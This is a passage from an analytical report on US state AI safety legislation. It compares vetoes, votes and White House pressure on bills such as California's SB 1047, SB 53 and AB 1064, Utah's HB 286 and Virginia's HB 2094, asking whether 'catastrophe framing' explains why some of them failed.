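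These links show that HB 286 had some of the same kind of support as SB 1047 and SB 53, but not that this support caused the White House's opposition. The article is openly partisan, and it came out after the legislative session ended on March 6, too late to affect the bill. Neither the memo nor Schultz's public explanation mentioned the donors. Officials could still have known about them, since both groups had endorsed the bill publicly, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was already attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Distrust of the backers is therefore a plausible private motive, but there is no direct evidence for it.

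Even The Dossier, which objected to the donors, also complained that the bill was a "compliance framework" for a few large companies and served Anthropic's commercial interests.

### Pressure on other Republican states

The White House lobbied against AI bills in at least six Republican-controlled states, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by PYMNTS. The table compares five measures from these states with Colorado's law.

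| Measure | Subject | What happened | Reported objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination | Trump's order named it, and the Justice Department joined a suit against it | Ideological bias and false answers |
| Utah HB 286 | Frontier safety and children's chatbots | The White House called it "unfixable", and the House shelved it | None beyond the AI agenda |
| Tennessee SB 2171 | Frontier safety and children's chatbots | Its sponsor cut the frontier provisions after a White House call | None reported |
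| Nebraska LB 1083 | Frontier safety | Legislators narrowed it to chatbots after White House pressure | None reported |
| Missouri liability bill | Harm caused by AI, legal personhood and deepfakes | Its sponsor began softening it after a White House call | Too broad, with steep penalties |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Children's chatbots and consumer disclosure | The White House contacted the House speaker, who refused to hold a vote | The federal government should be in charge |

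The Tennessee amendment is the most precise evidence of what officials wanted. Senator Ken Yager told a committee on April 7 that he had changed his bill "at the suggestion of the White House". He said it no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes the same pattern in several states, with the administration blocking safety rules like California's while letting chatbot bills proceed.

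This pattern gives the framing account some support, since the administration objected most consistently to bills on catastrophic risk. But it also fought measures unrelated to such risks. The Missouri bill, by Republican Senator Joe Nicola, would have made the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it caused. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the White House's director of intergovernmental affairs told Nicola that the bill was overly broad, that some penalties were "a bit steep" and that its limits on developers could hinder innovation. Trade associations had made the same complaints about discrimination bills.

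Federal opposition to Florida's bill is harder to explain. Governor Ron DeSantis's proposal would have given parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots and required companies to tell consumers when they were talking to AI, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Yet Sacks had said of child-safety laws, "We're not pushing back on that." The speaker's only explanation was that Trump wanted the federal government to be in charge. In this case, at least, the objection seems to have been to a state regulating AI at all.

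The threat to broadband money may have stopped other bills without any phone call. Two Republican senators in Missouri raised it against Nicola's bill. Estimates of what the state could lose range from almost $90 million in Mitchell's report to $900 million in MultiState's. Virginia Democrats shelved more than a dozen AI bills partly because they feared losing broadband money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. Legislators worried about losing that money have little reason to care whether a bill's supporters are doomers.

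The pressure also divided Republicans. Fifty Republican state legislators told Trump in a March 2026 letter that they were "deeply concerned" about officials urging colleagues to abandon AI bills. They argued that state laws were consistent with conservative principles.

### Did the doomer charge supply the motive?

The closest official statement of the charge was in the draft executive order that leaked in November 2025. The text, which Transformer published as *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, dismissed SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk and blamed laws such as California's and Colorado's on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks's allies often accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

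This charge made little sense against Colorado's discrimination law, which large technology companies had lobbied to weaken. The drafters also complained that the law might make developers "embed DEI in their programming", according to Zeteo (2025). The administration opposed DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) in many other areas. The drafters seem to have disliked the two laws for different reasons and then used the accusation of fearmongering against both.

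Trump's final order left out SB 53 and the accusation, but kept the task force, the threat to broadband money and the plan for a federal disclosure standard. Officials could evidently justify these measures publicly without mentioning doomers, though they may still have believed the accusation, and it may have made them more determined.

Officials' later behaviour is better evidence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in how administration officials talked about AI after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, following months in which they had dismissed national security risks. Yet in June, Trump still wanted Congress to override state AI laws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). If officials had wanted preemption mainly because they didn't believe in the danger, they should have wanted it less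 once they began to take the danger seriously.

The official explanation, that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of state laws, does not fit well with the opposition to Fiefia's bill. Sacks had praised Governor Hochul for bringing the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, as Model Republic pointed out. Fiefia's bill also copied SB 53, and it even included a way to bring its incident reports into line with federal rules. Model Republic, which is critical of Sacks, concluded that the aim was to stop "any and all" state AI bills. That conclusion is too broad, because Utah's companion chatbot bill advanced and Yager kept part of his bill. A wish to keep states from regulating AI developers, combined with some caution about opposing child protection, explains more of the cases.

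### Where companies and the administration differ

Companies and officials both wanted preemption and sometimes used the same arguments. Transformer noted that the draft order's claim that states were interfering with interstate commerce closely resembled a legal argument Andreessen Horowitz had published two months earlier.

Trump and the companies still had different aims. Trump's complaint about ideological bias was prominent in the order but does not appear in the company requests that Obsolete quotes. The draft order attacked SB 53 less than two months after Newsom signed it, although Meta had called the law a "positive step". OpenAI was "really pleased" that California could accept federal incident reports in place of its own. For these companies, SB 53 was tolerable and could even become the basis of a national rule.

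They also disagreed about what should replace state law. The White House was sceptical of any federal bill with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), while Google had asked for a national framework. A company that wants one predictable set of rules and an administration that wants almost none can campaign together against state laws, but they would disagree once Congress had to write federal ones.

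### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic itself warns of AI catastrophe, so its position is a useful test of whether the wish for a single national rule depends on hostility to doomers. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reported that the company, unlike most of its competitors, lobbied against the 2025 moratorium. Dario Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", but sympathised with the wish to simplify the rules. In June 2026, the company said Congress should not block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters.

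In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation of models, but not laws on children, privacy, consumer protection or how businesses use AI (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The laws it would have overridden included California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Anthropic had endorsed the California and Illinois laws.

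In return, the draft federal bill would have required developers to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to check their models. But the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of mass harm, and no other agency could have suspended one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

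AI safety advocates were among the draft's harshest critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had worked alongside Anthropic to support several state bills, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns. But the draft's list of state laws to override was similar to the one in the October version of the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, but he did not abandon preemption itself.

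Anthropic continued to support new state laws in the meantime. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic, Encode and the Secure AI Project backed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and recommended a requirement like Illinois's. Anthropic can consistently want strict state laws until Congress acts and a single federal law afterwards, though its draft was weaker than safety groups had expected.

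So a developer can want federal law to replace state safety rules without thinking warnings of catastrophe are foolish. Anthropic's draft was also much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would have removed the state rules that apply to Anthropic as a frontier developer but let states regulate discrimination and children's safety, where the cost of complying would also fall on many other businesses.

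## Vetoes, votes and outcomes compared across bills

The White House never explained why it considered Utah's HB 286 unfixable, but governors who veto a bill usually give legislators their reasons. If catastrophe framing helped industry win, we would expect governors to have vetoed mainly frontier safety bills and complained about exaggerated fears. We would also expect legislators to have been more reluctant to vote for those bills than for bills on discrimination or children.

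### Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate, since it covered only the largest and most expensive ones. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, in which case the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored where companies used a model, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

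Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and he said he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve." A month earlier, a coalition of trade groups and think tanks had told him that the harms were entirely theoretical.

He did accept a milder version of their argument. He came closest to criticising the bill's catastrophe framing when he called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". He seems to have thought the evidence was weaker for mass-casualty risks than for harms such as deepfakes.

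Newsom's later decisions cast doubt on his main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, covers only developers of the largest models and ignores where companies use them. He had also criticised SB 1047 for overlooking "critical decisions", but in 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which dealt with decisions about firing and disciplining workers. The blogger Zvi disputed his reasoning at the time in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that nobody could enforce limits on how people used a model once a company had developed it unsafely.

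Newsom may have cared more about the AI industry, since he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may also have wanted different advisers. After the veto, he turned to Fei-Fei Li for help with new guardrails. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Li had opposed the bill and that her AI startup had raised $230 million.

### Youngkin's veto and the $30 million estimate

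Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094, a bill on discrimination by high-risk AI systems, on March 24, 2025. In *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), he called it a "burdensome" framework that would cost the state jobs and investment. He argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and privacy, and that the bill would be especially hard on small firms without large legal departments.

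The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had made both of those arguments to Youngkin. He did not repeat the R Street Institute's warning about "speculative future fears", so he evidently didn't need that argument, though it was available to him.

How burdensome the bill would have been is open to dispute. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared it with the European Union's AI Act, which critics had called its model. The Virginia bill was about 6,000 words long, compared with almost 90,000 for the European law. Companies that followed recognised industry standards would have been presumed to comply with most of the main requirements. But CSIS also found that the bill put more duties on deployers than on developers. Many deployers would have been schools and small companies, which might have struggled to apply a 50-page technical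 standard.

Some consumer groups opposed the bill because they thought it was too weak. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) said it had so many loopholes that it would have protected almost nobody. Youngkin therefore faced opposition from both industry and some of the bill's natural supporters.

Accounts of the veto often say that HB 2094 would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million. National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts this figure in the middle of its summary of Youngkin's message, so readers could easily think it was his, but the message contains no cost estimate. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025), published the same day, attributes the figure to unnamed "industry analysts".

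The best-documented industry estimate is about ten times higher. Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that complying could cost "Virginia's AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs each time a developer updated a model. CIO Dive dates his association's analysis to February, a month before the veto. The phrase "nearly $30 million" may come from a misplaced decimal point, which would turn $290 million into $29 million, but this is only a guess because neither law firm note cites the analysis.

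A third estimate makes the lower figure look doubtful. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, expected small businesses to pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year and large corporations possibly more than $10 million. If three large corporations each paid that much, their costs alone would exceed $30 million. These estimates all came from opponents or unnamed analysts, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce itself told Youngkin that nobody had properly analysed how the bill would affect smaller businesses. Complaints about compliance costs could evidently help defeat a bill even though nobody had established the costs.

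### Newsom's vetoes of AB 1064 and SB 7

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the bill on companion chatbots and children. Its supporters cited lawsuits over the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, who had used chatbots heavily. If SB 1047 failed because its dangers seemed speculative, AB 1064 should have had a better chance, since its supporters could point to deaths that had already happened.

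The Computer & Communications Industry Association led the opposition. Its coalition's letter appears in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto*, a staff analysis that also reprints Newsom's message. The bill ruled out certain chatbot behaviour, including encouraging disordered eating and putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. The coalition asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. It argued that no developer of a general-purpose model could meet this standard, and that the bill "effectively BANS" such models for anyone under 18.

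Newsom agreed, writing that he supported the bill's aim but that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Trade groups had made a similar argument against SB 1047, complaining that developers could not guarantee what a model would never do. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The group was not a neutral source, but Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* also reported that technology groups had lobbied aggressively and that Newsom had largely taken their side.

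SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 7*, another staff analysis with a veto message, lists about 70 opponents, including hospitals, grocers, winegrape growers, car washes, counties and dozens of local chambers of commerce. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists eight.

Newsom objected that the bill would make employers send notices about "even the most innocuous tools", much as he had complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to basic functions. He also wanted to see first how well new state privacy regulations worked. Legislators had already removed provisions from the bill that let workers appeal a decision or sue, and had limited it to employers, excluding software vendors. Newsom still vetoed it, even though no one had linked it to human extinction.

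In these four veto messages, neither Newsom nor Youngkin rejected a bill because its backers were extreme. Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" and said he shared the concerns of the sponsors of AB 1064 and SB 7. Youngkin did not discuss HB 2094's supporters. Colorado's Governor Polis and New York's Governor Hochul, who signed bills they disliked, also complained about compliance duties and not about doomers.

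Newsom's veto message is weaker evidence of his motives than it may seem. He could have distrusted the Center for AI Safety and still written the same message, because he and Wiener were both Democrats who would have to work together again, and a governor gains little by publicly calling a colleague's allies fanatics. But such distrust could not explain his vetoes of AB 1064 and SB 7.

### Four bills before the same governor

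Newsom acted on a strict bill and a milder one in each of two fields, so these bills can be compared without having to account for differences between governors. Around the time he vetoed AB 1064, he signed SB 243, another bill on companion chatbots, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) lists alongside SB 53. SB 243 requires companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to report on those procedures to the state. Companies must also remind minors that they are talking to AI and prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for them.

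| | Catastrophic risk | Children and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter bill | SB 1047: vetoed | AB 1064: vetoed |
| Milder bill | SB 53: signed | SB 243: signed |

In both columns, Newsom vetoed the bill that could keep a product from its users and signed the one that relied more on plans, reports and notices. Catastrophe framing made no visible difference to his decisions. If it had been decisive, he would be expected to have treated the two stricter bills differently or rejected SB 53.

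The chatbot bills make a better comparison than SB 1047 and SB 53 because Newsom considered them together. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, he received a report from his own expert group, which gave SB 53 an authority that SB 1047 had lacked. He may also have had two reasons to veto SB 1047, its strictness and a premise he found speculative, either of which would have been enough.

### How legislators voted

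Legislative votes do not suggest that catastrophe framing deterred legislators. Michigan Public (2024) reported that California's legislators passed SB 1047 "overwhelmingly". In Utah's Republican-dominated legislature, a House committee approved HB 286 by 8 votes to 0. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0, and the Senate by 52 to 5. Democrats held 78 House seats and 40 Senate seats, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators voted for the bill.

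Virginia's discrimination bill fared much worse. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025) records that the House of Delegates first passed it 51 to 47, the Senate passed it 21 to 19, and the House then accepted the Senate's changes 52 to 46. Democrats held 51 seats in the House and 21 in the Senate, so the totals closely match the party balance, although at least one Republican delegate must have voted for the final version. The House let Youngkin's veto stand on April 2.

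California's official vote records for SB 7 and AB 1064 list legislators by name but not by party. The following table sorts the votes by party.

| Vote | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7, Senate (28–9) | 28 for, 0 against, 2 not voting | 0 for, 9 against, 1 not voting |
| SB 7, Assembly (45–17) | 45 for, 1 against, 14 not voting | 0 for, 16 against, 4 not voting |
| AB 1064, Senate (31–6) | 28 for, 0 against, 2 not voting | 3 for, 6 against, 1 not voting |
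| AB 1064, Assembly, final vote (60–8) | 56 for, 0 against, 4 not voting | 4 for, 8 against, 8 not voting |

Party explains most of the vote on SB 7, which no Republican supported, but not why 15 of the Assembly's 60 Democrats voted against the bill or did not vote. Some may have been absent, but legislators can also quietly withhold support from a party colleague's bill by not voting. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote California's law on training data, was one of the 14 who did not vote, though she voted for AB 1064. The most likely reason for the difference is that SB 7 affected employers in every district.

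A bill's subject also affected how Republicans voted. Seven Republicans across the two chambers voted for AB 1064, a children's bill, after none had voted for SB 7. The bill's terms changed some votes too. When the Assembly first voted on AB 1064, 12 Republicans opposed it and only Juan Alanis supported it. After the Senate narrowed the bill, three of those opponents, Leticia Castillo, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, voted for it.

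Party and subject therefore explain these votes better than catastrophe framing does. Republicans opposed a labour bill in California and almost all of them opposed a discrimination bill in Virginia, but many in Illinois and Utah voted for frontier safety bills even though those bills were tied to talk of catastrophe. Republicans may object less to rules for a few large technology companies than to rules for local employers, or they may be more comfortable legislating on public safety than on discrimination.

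A large majority also doesn't guarantee that legislators will defend a bill. AB 1064 passed with more than the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto in California (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate), but Newsom's veto stood. SB 7 had enough votes only in the Senate, and its veto also stood, according to LegiScan's *Comments*. Legislators risk little by voting for a popular bill that the governor is likely to veto. That could be true of SB 1047 as well, so legislators may have wanted it less than its easy passage suggests.

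### The ten bills side by side

The table brings together the ten bills rated earlier for their tie to catastrophe framing. "Few" means a handful of frontier developers.

| Bill | Tie | Firms bound | Industry position | Vote | Governor's action | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Strong | Few | Mostly opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable | Passed overwhelmingly | Vetoed | New regulator dropped before passage |
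| SB 53, California | Strong | Few | Anthropic in favour; trade associations opposed | Passed both chambers | Signed | Audits dropped and fines cut before passage |
| RAISE Act, New York | Strong | Few | Investors and trade groups opposed | Passed both chambers | Signed on condition of changes | Ban on unsafe releases dropped and fines cut |
| SB 315, Illinois | Strong | Few | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour; trade associations opposed | House 110–0, Senate 52–5 | Signed | Narrower than the bill it replaced |
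| HB 286, Utah | Partial | Few | White House opposed | House committee 8–0 | Never reached the governor | Shelved |
| SB 24-205, Colorado | Absent | Thousands | Opposed or seeking amendments | Passed both chambers | Signed "with reservations" | Delayed, then replaced |
| HB 2094, Virginia | Absent | Thousands | Opposed | House 52–46, Senate 21–19 | Vetoed | None after the veto |
| AB 1018, California | Absent | Thousands | Opposed | No final vote in 2025 | None in 2025 | Narrowed in August 2026 |
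| SB 7, California | Absent | Employers across the state | Opposed | Senate 28–9, Assembly 45–17 | Vetoed | Appeals and private lawsuits dropped before passage |
| AB 1064, California | Absent | Chatbot companies | Opposed | Senate 31–6, Assembly 60–8 | Vetoed | Narrowed before passage |

Excluding AB 1018 and HB 286, governors made clear decisions on eight bills. They signed three of the four with a strong tie and only one of the four without a tie. This is the opposite of what we would expect if catastrophe framing had caused bills to fail.

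| | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tie | 3 (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | 1 (SB 1047) |
| No tie | 1 (SB 24-205) | 3 (HB 2094, SB 7, AB 1064) |

However, eight bills are far too few to show that catastrophe framing helped. If the tie had no effect and governors signed four of the eight at random, there would be 70 possible sets of signed bills. In 16 of them, three of the signed bills have a strong tie, and in one set all four do. Another 17 sets are just as lopsided in the other direction, so chance would produce a difference at least this large in 34 of the 70 cases, or almost half the time.

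The result also depends on which bills we count. California's AB 2013, on training data, and SB 243 both became law, and neither was tied to catastrophe framing. Colorado's HB25-1212, the public safety bill backed by Encode and the Secure AI Project, died in the House. If we add those three and Utah's HB 286, and count the Colorado and Utah bills as tied to catastrophe framing, three of the six bills with a tie became law, as did three of the six without one.

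Sorting the bills by the duties they imposed explains their outcomes better. SB 1047, the first RAISE Act, SB 24-205, HB 2094, SB 7 and AB 1064 all restricted how companies could release or use AI, or required them to take reasonable care to prevent harm. None of the six survived as first passed. Governors vetoed four, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and Colorado replaced SB 24-205 before it took effect. SB 53, SB 315, AB 2013 and SB 243, which rely mainly on disclosure and written procedures, all became law. HB 286 was the only one of the milder bills that did not.

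This comparison is also open to challenge because someone who knows which bills failed may be inclined to call them strict. HB 2094 is a borderline case, since it contained a duty of care but CSIS thought most of its obligations concerned disclosure. Counting it as milder would mean that four of the six milder bills became law, while none of the five strict ones did in its original form. That would weaken the pattern, but a bill's duties would still predict its outcome better than catastrophe framing does.

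The table can't rule out a smaller effect. Catastrophe framing might have somewhat reduced support for SB 1047 without being the main reason it failed, or it might have forced Wiener to make extra concessions in SB 53. Detecting an effect of that size would require comparing many more bills with similar duties.

### Illinois after the moratorium proposal

Calls for bans became much more prominent in March 2026 with the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to stop data centre construction. Leicht predicted that moderate legislators would rush to condemn the idea. If calls for a pause also discredit moderate bills, frontier safety bills should have struggled that spring.

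Illinois passed SB 315 two months later with no votes against it in the House. The bill was stricter than the laws it copied because it required a yearly audit. In the same month, Colorado's legislators repealed most of the duties in their discrimination law, a law that had no connection with calls for a pause. A strong negative radical flank effect would not produce this combination of outcomes.

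The timing is only weak evidence about smaller effects, because other things changed that spring. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, which made the risks of advanced AI easier to believe. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and Illinois Democrats had large majorities. Without the moratorium proposal, sponsors might have won even tougher terms. Colorado's retreat had begun long before March.

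The moratorium bill could even have helped SB 315 by making it look mild. But the vote would look the same if most legislators had ignored the moratorium bill, which was about construction and was before a different legislature.

The moratorium bill also cannot explain the defeat of HB 286 in Utah, because the White House had already sent its memo against that bill in February. A better test would compare one legislature's votes on similar bills before and after a prominent call for a pause. The Illinois vote shows only that such a call does not necessarily defeat a moderate bill.

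### Few firms, party control and missing bills

These outcomes are hard to compare mainly because the bills strongly tied to catastrophe framing applied to so few firms. A grocer or hospital has no reason to fight SB 53 but has a direct interest in SB 7. Legislators may have passed frontier safety bills easily because few local employers complained, which would hide any damage the framing did to the bills' chances.

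SB 7 also applied to the state as an employer. Legislative staff gave an example in which ten state agencies each hired two people to comply, at a total cost of $3 million a year. This gave Newsom a budgetary reason to dislike SB 7 that applied much less, or not at all, to SB 1047.

AB 1064 avoids part of this problem because it was aimed at chatbot companies rather than ordinary employers. It had no tie to catastrophe framing, yet it drew fierce opposition and was vetoed. But it is only one bill. No state has considered a bill that was presented as protection against extinction and also bound thousands of local businesses, so we don't know how much worse such a bill would have done than Colorado's.

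Party control also affects the outcomes. HB 2094 passed a legislature with narrow Democratic majorities and went to a Republican governor two months after President Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order. The same bill might well have become law under a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois had Democratic governors and legislatures, so their frontier bills did not face divided government. In Utah, Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governorship, but the Republican White House objected to the state's bill.

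The comparison includes mostly bills that got far enough to become well known. CIO Dive reported MultiState's count that states enacted nearly 100 of the 635 AI bills proposed in 2024, or about 16%. Governors signed four of the ten bills in the table, so those ten are not typical. Most bills die in committee, sometimes without a recorded vote, and leave few letters and no veto message. Roll calls and vetoes would not show if a committee chair dropped a frontier safety bill because its supporters seemed like doomers, or dropped a discrimination bill after a call from a local employer.
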